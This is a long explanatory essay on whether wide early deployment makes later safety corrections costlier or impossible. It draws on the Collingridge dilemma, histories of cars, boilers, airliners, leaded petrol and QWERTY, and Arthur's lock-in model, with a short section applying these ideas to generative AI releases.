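# Whether early deployment of a technology prevents later design and safety corrections

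## What it means for a correction to come too late

Makers and regulators often improve a technology after its release, because use reveals faults that testing missed. But wide use also gives people reasons to keep the technology as it is, because they learn to use it, invest in it, build other things on it and write rules that assume it. Scholars of technology have long argued about which effect is stronger, and the argument now bears on generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request. Deployment means making a technology available for real use outside its developer's tests, whether to a few users or to the public. A correction is a change made after deployment to a technology's design, safeguards or rules of use to remove a fault or a harm.

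The motor car shows how early correction can become difficult. In July 1908 Lord Montagu of Beaulieu, a keen motorist, estimated in the House of Lords that Britain had roughly 60,000 cars and 40,000 motorcycles (UK Parliament, 1908). Nobody in the debate disputed that cars threw up dust. A Royal Commission had reported two years earlier that the dust did material damage, and a market gardener had told the Commission that it ruined the value of his produce. The Commission saw three possible remedies, which were to alter the car, treat the roads or regulate speed. Lord Willoughby, who opened the debate, dismissed the first two, saying that nobody had yet invented a car that raised no dust at twenty miles an hour and that tyres would soon wear through any specially prepared surface. He wanted a limit of about ten miles an hour in villages, though he admitted that the existing limit of twenty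 had proved impossible to enforce because society had set itself to thwart the police. Montagu replied that drastic legislation would hurt many workers and a large amount of capital.

By 1908, only twelve years after Parliament first made motoring possible, drivers' habits, jobs and invested money already stood in the way of a change. The peers might still have shaped the car fairly easily, but they talked mostly about dust. It came from the roads, which had unsealed surfaces of loosely packed broken stone, as Tring Local History Museum's *Roads, and Those in Tring* explains. People did solve that problem, and Montagu was right to put his hopes in the new paving that Hampshire villages were trying out. Willoughby also raised accidents, citing a newspaper count of 215 deaths in the previous year, but Montagu thought the number of accidents small for the mileage. Accidents, pollution and suburban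 sprawl turned out to be larger harms than dust. By the end of the century, cars and motorbikes had a part in more than a million deaths a year worldwide, as Stilgoe (2026) recounts in *Self-driving taxis are coming to London*.

### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge gave this predicament its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He says that people can control a technology in its early stages but cannot yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Writers now call this the Collingridge dilemma. Morozov (2012), in *The Collingridge Dilemma*, describes it as a trade-off between knowing a technology's impact and being able to influence its course.

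Two problems can make a correction come too late. The information problem is that nobody can yet see the harm. Stilgoe notes that in 1896 an American car magazine, *The Horseless Age*, promised that motorcars would make accidents "less frequent". There was little experience to check the claim against. The power problem is that people who do see the harm cannot easily act on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support as requirements for acting. The conditions in society that favour good knowledge also often clash with those that favour control.

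Either problem can occur without the other. Tobacco companies learned from their own research that cigarettes caused cancer and kept marketing them for decades, a case that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites along with the painkiller OxyContin. More information inside those firms would have changed little. Some delays are also unrelated to how much people depend on a product. Legal institutions move more slowly than technology, which policy scholars call the pacing problem, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats it as compounding the Collingridge dilemma. In 1908, the government's spokesman told the Lords that other business had left no room for a motor-car bill. The same lack of time would have delayed a bill on any product, even one that nobody depended on.

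In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) remark that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. They find that his statement rests on three assumptions, about time, knowledge and who holds power. They also question its picture of technology moving in a line from research to market while the people who would control it stand outside. That picture does not fit well when a company keeps changing its product while millions use it, because "after deployment" may still be early in the life of the design.

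### Costlier, later, or no longer possible

"Costly and slow" makes two claims about correction, neither of which is that it has become impossible. Later writers have not always kept to these claims. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* says only that change is costly once a technology has become entrenched. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) says that undesirable effects may be difficult to reverse. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, write that change becomes "exceedingly costly or even impossible", though they add that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. A reader who moves between these works can easily mistake evidence that correction is costly for evidence that it is impossible.

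Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. Showing that deployment raised this cost would require pricing the same change twice, once while the product existed only as a plan or a small trial and again after it had spread. The second price would include refitting what people had already bought, retraining them and compensating those who lose out from the change. It would also have to account for what everyone had learned in the meantime, since years of use may reveal a cheaper remedy than anyone knew of at the start. Control cost therefore need not rise steadily, and the dust case suggests that it sometimes falls.

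Leaded petrol is an example of a delayed correction. At a one-day hearing in the United States in 1925, many experts warned of the new fuel's likely effects on health. The phase-out began only in the 1970s, and in Europe a 1998 protocol started a phase-out that was to run until 2005, according to Needleman and Gee in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. The gap of roughly half a century between the warning and the start of the remedy shows that the correction was delayed, but not how much of the delay came from the number of cars already burning the fuel, from scientific dispute, or from sellers who did not want to stop. Separating these causes requires a comparison, for instance with a country or a product where the same warning arrived before wide use. The comparison also has to account for the fact that deployment can bring a correction forward by exposing a fault that would otherwise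 have stayed hidden.

The hardest claim to establish is that a correction has become impossible, because a correction that has not happened yet looks the same as one that never will. In 1960, an observer could have cited thirty-five years of leaded petrol as evidence that it would never be removed, but countries later phased it out. Better evidence would be a reason why nobody can make the change however much they spend, such as copies of the technology that nobody can find, or a record of people with the money, authority and will to make the change who tried and failed.

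The fact that a harm is permanent is little evidence that the technology can no longer be corrected. Eguiluz and colleagues recount that the drug thalidomide left more than 10,000 babies with severe physical abnormalities, and that the United States responded with amendments requiring rigorous clinical trials of new drugs. No law could undo the injuries, however, and learning by mistakes does more damage when the harm is permanent.

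### What there is to correct

People who ask whether a technology can still change may mean any of four things, of which the next version is usually the easiest to change. On 20 July 1908, a member of the House of Commons asked whether the government would warn manufacturers that after a certain day it would register no car capable of more than twenty miles an hour (UK Parliament, 1908). Such a rule would have constrained designers without affecting existing owners.

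Another member, Harold Cox, went further and asked about barring from the public highway any motor vehicle that could exceed fifteen miles an hour on level ground. This ban would have applied to vehicles already in use. Each such vehicle has an owner who paid for it, and to correct it someone must find it and then either alter it or take it off the road.

A shared standard is a convention or common part, such as a fuel or a road surface, that many makers and users must all use. No carmaker could have ended leaded petrol alone, because engines, refineries and filling stations had to be compatible. For such standards, coordination may be a bigger obstacle to correction than engineering.

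Finally, habits and institutions grow up around a product. The motorists who ignored the speed limit in 1908 are a simple example. A subtler one is how people understood "safety". *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains that the American car industry long presented road safety as a matter of educating drivers, enforcing the law and engineering better roads, rather than changing the design of the vehicle. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) turned attention to the car itself, and above all to the "second collision", in which the occupant strikes the inside of the vehicle. Regulators had to see the car as part of the problem before they could demand a different one.

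A technology can be easy to correct at one of these levels and hard to correct at another. A car manufacturer can redesign next year's model, but last year's stays on the road, and the suburbs built around car ownership will outlast both. Genus and Stirling draw a related distinction from Collingridge between corrigibility, which is how easily someone can fix a particular error, and controllability, which is the wider society's ability to steer a technology's overall direction in time and without too much expense or disruption. A firm may fix faults every week while nobody outside it has any say in the product's direction.

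Four terms describe the resistance to correction. The first is the installed base, which means the copies, machines and users already in place when somebody proposes a change. In Britain, the installed base of cars grew from 8,000 to 21 million over the twentieth century, according to the Tring museum.

Entrenchment is the growth of habits, investments, dependent systems and interests that make a technology harder to change. According to Genus and Stirling's summary, Collingridge found a self-reinforcing form of entrenchment in energy planning, in which planners forecast rising demand and build supply to meet it, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and their consumption then seems to confirm the forecast.

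Lock-in is the narrower case in which users stay with a design even though a better one exists, because switching would take each of them too much money or effort. A technology can have a huge installed base and be deeply entrenched without lock-in, if people keep it only because nothing better is available.

Path dependence means that a present outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on present costs and benefits. Two countries with the same cars and roads may drive on opposite sides, and only their histories explain the difference. Path dependence is not always harmful, since either side of the road works if everyone keeps to it.

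### The case of generative AI

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training the program on large amounts of text. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) observed that few organisations could then afford to build a leading model from scratch, but that services gave the public wide access to such models and anyone who held a trained model could easily share it.

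How people access an AI model strongly affects whether its developer can correct it after release. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers and users reach it over the internet, so the provider can withdraw it or replace it for everyone with a single update. People can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run copies that the developer does not control. The developer can improve the next release but cannot change the copies people already have.

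OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a hosted language model, on 30 November 2022. Slaughter (2024), in *Human agency and the technoscientific dilemma*, describes the rapid uptake and surge of capital investment that followed. *The Ethics of Generative AI* warns that such speed makes systems more likely to become entrenched before anyone has examined them properly. That worry is reasonable, but a system can be adopted quickly without yet being entrenched. Users who arrived within a few weeks may be able to leave as quickly, depending on what they have come to rely on.

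Some effects of release persist after a product is withdrawn. A provider can switch off a chatbot quickly, but the text it has already produced would remain in archives. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) reports that text from generative models is now common in Wikipedia, news articles and scientific papers, so future models will train on a mixture of human and machine writing. Models that train on the output of earlier versions can lose accuracy and diversity.

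### Four positions

Some people argue that use makes technology safe because they can find and fix faults in service. Their favourite example is aviation. Eguiluz and colleagues report that the odds of a fatal accident in the United States fell from about 1 in 25,000 departures in 1959 to 1 in 29 million in recent years, though they credit regulation for much of the gain. Others draw on the economist W. Brian Arthur's 1989 work to argue that early adoption can lock in a design before anyone knows whether it is the best one. Collingridge thought people could keep their decisions reversible by choosing technologies that are cheap to change if they prove mistaken. Others answer that some failures leave no second attempt. They have in mind cases such as extinction from AI, a risk ranked with pandemics and nuclear war in a public statement that Eguiluz and colleagues quote.

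## The case that technologies become safe through use

People who expect use to make technology safer argue that designers can test a machine only under the conditions they think of, and that customers then use it under others. Nathan Rosenberg, an economic historian, argued in *Inside the Black Box* (1982) that innovations are often highly imperfect at first and that some faults appear only after extensive use. One of his examples is metal fatigue in aeroplanes, the slow cracking of metal under repeated stress. Another is from Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone system, whose engineers admitted they had underestimated how hard it would be to program electronic exchanges for every situation. They could fix the faults only by letting the exchanges handle real calls.

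Rosenberg calls this process "learning by using", and the gains can be large. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) cites his figure that a jet engine may cost only 30 per cent as much to maintain after a decade in service as it did at first.

Henry Petroski, who taught engineering and history at Duke University, argued that engineers learn mainly from failure. Novel Investor's notes on *To Engineer is Human* quote him as saying that the first aim of design is to prevent failure, and that a colossal disaster is therefore a failure of design. A bridge's collapse shows engineers mistakes in their reasoning that can go unnoticed while it stands, because a standing bridge has survived only the loads it has met so far.

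The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) applied this idea to public policy in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that nobody can know every consequence of a new technology in advance, so a rule that requires a guarantee against error before any trial forbids anything new. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test. He also argued that proving no harm will occur is extremely expensive, because someone can always suggest another way for things to go wrong, and that with fewer trials people find and correct fewer mistakes.

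In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky added that caution can also harm people. If a rule makes new technologies harder to try, people keep using old ones, whose dangers a replacement might have reduced. He wanted to judge a technology by its net benefit rather than by whether it did any harm.

Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, preventing dangers before they occur, with resilience, the capacity to recover from them afterwards. Short (1990) reports in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* that Wildavsky preferred anticipation when people could predict a danger and knew what to do about it. In other cases, he wanted society to sample the unknown "in small doses". Even in his letter defending nuclear power, he said he would want to limit it if it seemed likely to dominate the energy industry, because a country with several sources of energy can fall back on the others.

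Rosenberg quotes a similar warning from William Hughes, who studied power stations. Hughes argued that experience takes time and that a company cannot gain it faster by building more copies of a new design. He thought the best number of pioneering units in the first two or three years was perhaps two or three, or half a dozen. The strongest form of the case therefore supports using a new design early on a small scale much more than releasing it to millions of people at once. AI developers also use this argument to defend releasing their systems in steps.

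### From failure to redesign

Use makes a product safer only if the product fails in a way that somebody notices, somebody works out why, designers change it, and the change reaches the other copies.

Von Hippel and Tyre studied the problems that users found with two new machines in the factories of a large computer manufacturer. One machine inspected dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed components on them. Users found 27 problems serious enough to merit repair, and 22 of these surprised both users and developers. For example, the placing machine located each board with a camera that worked well in the laboratory but sometimes failed in the factory. Engineers visited the factory and found that the camera failed on light yellow boards. The factory had sent them green samples, and nobody had thought to ask whether the colour varied.

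In 15 of the 22 surprises, the information that would have prevented the problem already existed while the engineers were designing the machine, and in ten of those the designers had it. In one case, they knew the factory used solder paste but tested with adhesive tape, because handling solder would have meant complying with rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, the mounds of paste pushed components sideways. The other seven problems arose from changes people made after installation. For example, engineers thinned the film on the boards for an unrelated reason, and the inspection machine began to give false readings.

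These findings only partly support Rosenberg. No test before installation could have caught a problem that did not yet exist, but better questions and more realistic trials might have caught some of the others. Checking everything would still have been impractical, because a circuit board has many properties and its colour mattered only once the engineers chose a camera. The count also doesn't show what share of all faults testing misses, because von Hippel and Tyre included only problems that people observed in the field.

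The factories were also an unusually good place to learn. When a machine stopped, its operators complained, and developers from the same company came to look. Users elsewhere may not notice a fault or know whom to tell, and a maker who hears of it may have little reason to pay for a fix. Even a good redesign doesn't protect people who are still using old machines that haven't been modified.

### Steam boilers

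American steam boilers were widely used, and failed visibly, long before they became safe. In the 1850s one exploded almost every four days, according to Munich Re's company history of an insurer, *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. In 1865 an explosion aboard the Mississippi steamer *Sultana* killed more than 1,800 people. Most people dismissed such disasters as acts of God, and factory owners assumed that their boilers would explode and that they would lose a worker or two.

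As long as people thought this way, they learned nothing from an explosion. To diagnose the cause, they also needed facts that witnesses rarely wrote down. One engineer, who compiled a list of 1,046 boiler explosions in the nineteenth century that killed 4,076 people, complained that most accounts left out the boiler's construction, dimensions and working pressure.

Members of a discussion group called the Polytechnic Club rejected fatalism about boiler explosions and founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in June 1866. An insurer pays for explosions, so it gains by preventing them, and it can refuse to cover an owner who ignores its inspectors. According to Munich Re's *The history of HSB*, the company's "Hartford Standards" quickly became specifications for designing, building and maintaining boilers.

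Boiler explosions did not fall at once. *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, an 1881 Scientific American article, reports that the insurer counted 170 explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* puts the number at 159. Both figures are well above the rate of about 90 a year in the 1850s. There were surely more boilers by 1880, so each one may have become safer, but it is impossible to tell without a count of boilers, and another generation of use had not solved the problem by itself.

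The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) was founded in the same year. Legend has it that the founders met to deal with unsafe boilers, but according to their own history, they mainly wanted a way to exchange technical information and a place to socialize. The society did not publish its boiler code, a set of rules for design and construction, until 1915 (Smith 2020, *Boiler Explosion*).

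In 1915, boiler inspectors recorded 26,808 cases of sediment or loose scale alone, according to *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an actuarial paper. The paper reports that inspection lowered insurers' losses relative to their premiums, and warns that spending less on inspections could greatly increase those losses. Inspection also changed how people learned about boilers, because an inspector who found a corroded plate could learn much of what an explosion would have shown without anyone being killed.

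ACHR News, a trade publication, counted 127 deaths from boiler and pressure-vessel accidents in North America over the ten years from 1992, or just under 13 a year. The yearly figure is about a twentieth of the toll in 1880, even though it also covers other pressure vessels. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the code, inspection and better steel. Factories also replaced many of their steam engines with electric motors, which removed the danger there without making boilers safer.

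### Airliners

Aviation authorities could ground a whole fleet. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in commercial service, shows why that mattered. After a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954, its operator, the British Overseas Airways Corporation, withdrew the fleet. Engineers modified the aircraft to guard against the causes they thought most likely. Flights resumed in March, and a second Comet broke up about two weeks later.

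The British government then withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness. Investigators at Farnborough put a whole fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside the fuselage to simulate flights, until the metal tore from fatigue. A strengthened Comet entered service in 1958. The failed repair after the first crash had given people a reason to resume flying, which shows that redesign without a diagnosis can be worse than no redesign.

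In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated a passenger's risk of dying on a journey by dividing passenger deaths by boardings. Worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement*. The figure was one in 1.3 million in 1988–1997 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk roughly halved each decade and was about 39 times lower in the last period than in the first.

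A single year's airline death toll can be misleadingly high or low. Twelve people died in 2017 and 473 in 2018, and MIT News reports that Barnett prefers to compare decades for this reason. *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis* (Learmount, 2026) reports 11 fatal airline accidents and 420 deaths in 2025. The number of fatal accidents was slightly below average, but the number of deaths was well above the recent average of 276 a year because more than half of them came from one Air India crash.

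The trend shows that a technology in very wide use can keep getting safer for half a century, but not that use was the cause. Barnett says that the paper does not explain what caused the improvement. He suggests a mixture of extensive training, new equipment such as systems that warn pilots of a possible collision, and rigorous work by the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying in the United States, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents there.

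Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by their air safety records. In 2018–2022, passengers in the most dangerous group died at 36.5 times the rate of those in the safest, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. Airlines around the world fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models, so design alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Training, maintenance, airports and regulators probably account for much of it, though older aircraft and harder terrain may matter too. Risk in the most dangerous group also roughly halved, but Barnett notes that those countries could in theory catch up faster by applying what others have already learned.

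Wildavsky drew a bolder conclusion from trends of this kind. He reasoned that since society gets safer even though people keep introducing new hazards, the new things must bring more safety than danger. Short objects that scientists discovered many of these hazards through careful monitoring, and that much of the gain in public health came from their discoveries. He doubts that so much monitoring would have happened if governments had been as passive as Wildavsky wanted. The histories of boilers and airliners support Short on this point. In both cases, use exposed the failures, but the safety gains depended heavily on people who investigated them and could refuse insurance or ground an aircraft.

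### Failures that experience may not remove

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that even good investigators could make every technology safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* sets out his theory. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators do not expect. It is tightly coupled when there is so little slack between the parts that one failure quickly causes the next. In a system with both properties, small failures can combine to defeat the safeguards and bring down the system before anyone understands what is happening.

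Three Mile Island was his model case. Four things failed there, three of which had failed before. Operators could easily have handled each failure separately. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Over half of the reactor core melted.

Combinations of failures are a serious problem for anyone who relies on learning from use. In a machine with 1,000 parts, there are 1,000 ways for a single part to fail, but nearly half a million possible pairs of failures and more than 166 million sets of three. Most of these combinations are harmless. Long service can reveal most single failures, but it will never test more than a tiny fraction of the combinations. Backup systems help only if they fail independently, and sometimes they do not. In 1985 the rear pressure bulkhead of a Japan Airlines 747 gave way, and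 the aircraft lost pressure in all four hydraulic systems (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009). The crash killed 520 people.

Perrow classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled systems, so the airline record is an obvious test of his theory. A post on the LSE blog points out that American commercial aviation has become much more complex and safer since the 1960s. If complexity and tight coupling set a minimum accident rate, airlines have not yet reached it.

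That reply weakens the pessimistic reading of Perrow more than it weakens his theory. He said system accidents were inevitable but rare, and gave no rate that the figures could contradict. He also held that most accidents come from the failure of a single component and are preventable, and preventing them could account for much of the improvement in aviation. Some of the rest may have come from changes to the system's structure. *Accidents, Normal* describes the jet engine as less complex than the piston engine it replaced, and explains that separation rules and narrow routes loosened the coupling in air traffic control. According to the entry, almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have become less so, and nuclear plants may yet do the same.

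Perrow advised redesigning the most dangerous systems, scaling them back sharply or abandoning them, because of how large a catastrophe they could cause. Airlines could learn slowly from accidents because even a terrible crash destroys one aircraft and leaves the rest of the fleet available for study and repair. Their record is little reassurance about a technology whose first system accident might kill a large part of a population.

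### When learning from failure works

Learning through use depends on failures that people can see, and near-disasters are easy to miss. After the 1984 chemical accident in Bhopal, India, which killed at least 4,000 people, the United States government looked back over 20 years and counted 17 American chemical releases with the same catastrophic potential. None had become a disaster, because some other condition, such as an unfavorable wind or a crowd nearby, was missing. These releases provided much of the information that a disaster would have, but someone had to look for it.

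Failures also have to come before many people have copied the design. In a lecture reported by Northwestern University (2012), Petroski imagined that the *Titanic* had missed its iceberg. Each safe crossing would have strengthened the belief that the ship was unsinkable, and competitors would have built larger and faster ships with the same faulty bulkheads and fewer lifeboats. A fault that develops slowly also lets confidence grow before the failure. In old boilers with overlapping plates, cracks can grow along the seam for decades where a hammer test will not find them. A boiler in use since 1902 may therefore be unsafe, and Farm Collector, a magazine for hobbyists, warns that every firing from cold makes such cracks worse.

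A technology can become safer through use only if the damage it causes is small enough for people to recover and apply the lesson. Who suffers the damage also matters. Short criticizes Wildavsky for adding up benefits and harms across society while paying little attention to who received which. Passengers on early Comets were exposed to danger, and the knowledge gained mostly helped later passengers. People are more likely to accept such a risk if they know about it and can refuse it, but somebody living beside a chemical plant often cannot.

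Investigators must also be able to trace the harm to its cause. A wrecked aircraft leaves parts to examine, but leaded petrol harmed whole populations, and no single injury could be traced to the fuel. Even after an obvious accident, investigators may have an interest in what they find. *Accidents, Normal* notes that they usually blame operators first, because a company can then retrain its staff instead of changing the equipment. They also tend to blame whatever conditions they find at the scene, without checking how many plants had the same conditions but no accident.

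Finally, someone must be able to impose the remedy on owners and makers who would rather not pay for it. Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boiler insurers could refuse cover, but that power was useful only while preventing accidents was profitable for them. Perrow's theory covers a later case in which a large reinsurance company, a firm that insures other insurers, found that it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by inspecting property. It cut its inspectors and took on riskier buildings. Its trading profits more than covered the extra claims, while the public suffered more fires and explosions.

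## The case that early adoption locks a design in

When the remedy for a faulty design is a safer rival, it works only if customers choose it over the design that their colleagues already use, mechanics already repair and schools already teach. Some economists argue that an early lead can keep people adopting the older design even after a better one becomes available.

### Why popularity adds to a design's value

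A design has increasing returns to adoption when its value to each user rises as more people use it, partly because costs fall. A manufacturer that sells more machines can spread the cost of its factory over them, and its engineers learn from customers how to make the next version cheaper and more reliable. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, borrows Rosenberg's phrase "learning by using" and gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once the first designs had flown. The learning that makes a technology safer therefore also favours whichever design people adopted first, because engineers have less experience of its rivals in use.

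Users also benefit directly when others adopt the same design, which economists call a network effect. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, where a track gauge is more valuable to a company if more of the lines it connects with use the same gauge. A popular design also attracts complementary products, such as spare parts for a car or films for a video recorder, and gives people a reason to train on it. Expectations matter too, because somebody who buys a machine that will need parts and trained staff for years wants to know what other people will buy. Arthur notes that a belief about which design will prevail can be self-fulfilling even when it has very little basis.

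Not every technology gains advantages as more people use it. Hydroelectric power becomes costlier as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first. In cotton spinning, two machines called the ring and the mule shared the market until the 1920s. The ring was more efficient but could spin only a narrow range of cotton grades, so manufacturers with access to different cotton bought different machines. Anyone who claims that a design is locked in has to show that its advantages grow with use.

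### Two designs and two kinds of buyer

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives the best-known account of how a small lead becomes permanent. It grew partly out of the 1983 paper. In Arthur's model, people choose one at a time between two new designs, A and B, when their old machines wear out. They know what each design offers that day and cannot wait for a better offer. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. Nobody can predict which type will choose next. Arthur calls the accidents that determine the order "small events".

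To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose R-types value A at 10 and B at 6, S-types value A at 6 and B at 10, and each earlier adopter of a design adds 0.1 to its value. At first everyone buys the design they prefer, and A's lead over B rises and falls at random. For an S-type, A is worth 6 plus a tenth of its number of adopters, and B is worth 10 plus a tenth of its number. Once A leads by more than 40 adopters, it is worth more than B even to S-types, so they buy it too. From then on A's lead grows with every sale, and B never recovers. The same would happen in reverse if B got more than 40 adopters ahead.

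If B's maker then finds a safety improvement worth 3 to each user, as much as thirty more adopters, an S-type values B at 13 before counting its other users. She returns to B as long as A's lead is no more than 70. Above 70 she still buys A, although B would be better for the average buyer if both designs had the same number of users.

Below a lead of 70, the improvement gives B a chance but no guarantee, because R-types go on buying A. The standard mathematics of random walks gives the odds, if each new buyer is equally likely to be of either type:

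| A's lead when B improves | Next S-type buys | B's chance of taking the market without the improvement | B's chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 50% | 87% |
| 30 | B | 13% | 50% |
| 50 | B | 0% | 26% |
| 65 | B | 0% | 7% |
| 71 | A | 0% | 0% |

The deadline for the improvement is hard to see coming. On average, about 1,700 people buy before either design gets 41 ahead, and the leader then has only about 51 per cent of the users. From that point everyone buys the leader, although someone watching market shares would think the contest was still open. If A is the leader, the improvement would come too late after only thirty more sales, so B's maker could have a year or a day to act, depending on how fast A sells.

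Paying people to choose B becomes less practical as A's lead grows. When A leads by 100 sales, an S-type would want more than 6 in compensation to choose B, and the sum rises by 0.1 with every further sale of A. Arthur concludes that small subsidies will not revive an excluded technology, but large ones may swing the whole market and drive out the leader.

These results depend on the gains from adoption growing without limit. Suppose the gains stop growing once a design has thirty users, perhaps because engineers have learned most of what there is to learn. A's head start is then worth at most 3, less than the 4 an S-type loses by buying A, so S-types keep buying B and the two designs share the market. Arthur allows for this case. A claim of lock-in therefore needs evidence of how large the gains become, as well as that they exist.

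The example also assumes that the buyer values the improvement. A driver who gave up leaded petrol for a cleaner fuel would have received only a tiny part of the benefit. Buyers may pay almost nothing extra for a safety improvement that mainly protects other people. Such an improvement can fail even when no competing design has a head start, and in that case early adoption is not the cause.

### The typewriter keyboard

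*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the argument its most famous case. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Its metal typebars tended to clash and jam when struck in quick succession. Because they hit the underside of the paper, out of the typist's sight, a jam could produce a string of repeated letters before anyone noticed. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the clashes. Mechanics at Remington, the arms maker that took over manufacture in 1873, finished the layout, which is called QWERTY after the first letters of its top row.

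QWERTY's success was not inevitable. The typewriter that introduced it cost $125 and went on sale during a depression, and David estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival makers soon offered typewriters without the jamming problem. Some used the Ideal keyboard, which had DHIATENSOR in the main row because those ten letters can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

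David attributes the change to touch typing, which means typing without looking at the keys. It appeared late in the 1880s, and its inventors adapted it to Remington's keyboard. An employer who bought a QWERTY machine could then hire from a larger pool of trained typists, and a typist who learned QWERTY could work in more offices. Each person who chose QWERTY made it more attractive to the next. Few employers had a reason to pay for training on another keyboard, because a typist could take the skill to a different firm.

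As typewriter engineering improved, makers could rearrange the keys cheaply, but typists could not easily change what they had learned, so makers adapted their machines to the typists. David argues that this locked the industry into "the wrong system" too early. As evidence, he cites the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. He reports that United States Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that the cost of retraining typists on it would be recovered within ten days of their return to full-time work.

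If the Navy's figure was right, users stayed locked in despite an enormous incentive to switch. But David called his story illustrative and said it was still an open empirical question how much of the world works this way.

Arthur suspected that it was quite a lot. He suggested that petrol cars gained a decisive edge over steam cars in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models were temporarily better than the steam models of the day and large manufacturers switched to them. A 1970 study for NASA estimated that a steam engine could weigh about as much as an ordinary car engine and cost no more to fuel. But this was a paper estimate for an engine that had not had seventy years of improvement, and Arthur himself advised caution about such engineering claims.

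He thought a different sequence was more common in practice than the race in his model. People adopt a technology that suits the conditions of the time, and by the time those conditions change, users and equipment have adapted to it. His examples include the narrow gauge of British railways and the American colour television system. Many safety corrections follow this sequence, except that people's knowledge of the harm changes rather than the conditions, so the original choice may have been sensible.

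### From submarines to power stations

The economist Robin Cowan argued in a 1990 article that early adoption locked nuclear power into one type of reactor. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water, which engineers call light water, to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Canada, Britain and France all built early reactors that used heavy water, or gas with graphite, instead. The United States Navy favoured light water because it wanted a compact reactor for submarines. Westinghouse, which had built the Navy's first submarine reactor, then supplied the reactor for the power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957.

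When American utilities began ordering reactors in large numbers in the 1960s, light-water manufacturers had more experience than their rivals, and every order added to it. Cowan argued that the Navy's early work on submarine reactors had given light water a lead that other designs could not close. A submarine needs a compact reactor, but a power station has plenty of room, so the design that suited the Navy was not necessarily the best one for generating electricity.

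Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* attributes the dominance of light-water reactors to similar forces, including learning and the gains companies make when others use the same technology and its supporting infrastructure. It also reports that experience raised output in several reactor families. Other designs could evidently improve with use too, which fits Cowan's account, in which they fell behind because they were used less.

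It is harder to show that a better reactor lost. The physicist Harold Agnew argued in *Scientific American* in 1981 that gas-cooled reactors had safety advantages, but he was then president of General Atomic, a company that developed them. No mature gas-cooled industry of the same size as the light-water industry ever existed, so nobody can compare their accident records. Almost every claim that a worse technology won has the same gap in its evidence.

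In a later model, Cowan considered buyers who do not know which of two technologies is better. Each trial of a technology improves it and gives buyers more information about it, so they may settle on the worse one before they have tested the other fairly. A central planner might do better by paying for more trials of both. The model supports Hughes's advice to build only a few pioneering power units at first and adds a reason to spread them over more than one design.

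### Waiting for somebody else to move

A group of users can fail to switch to a new technology even if every one of them would gain from it. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied this problem in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985). Suppose two firms would each gain 3 if both moved to a new standard, but a firm that moved alone would lose 5. A firm should go first only if it thinks the chance that the other will follow is greater than five in eight, so if each puts the chance at one half, neither moves.

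*QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a researcher's online notebook, describes this outcome as a Nash equilibrium that is not Pareto-efficient. This means that nobody can do better by changing course alone, but some other arrangement would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

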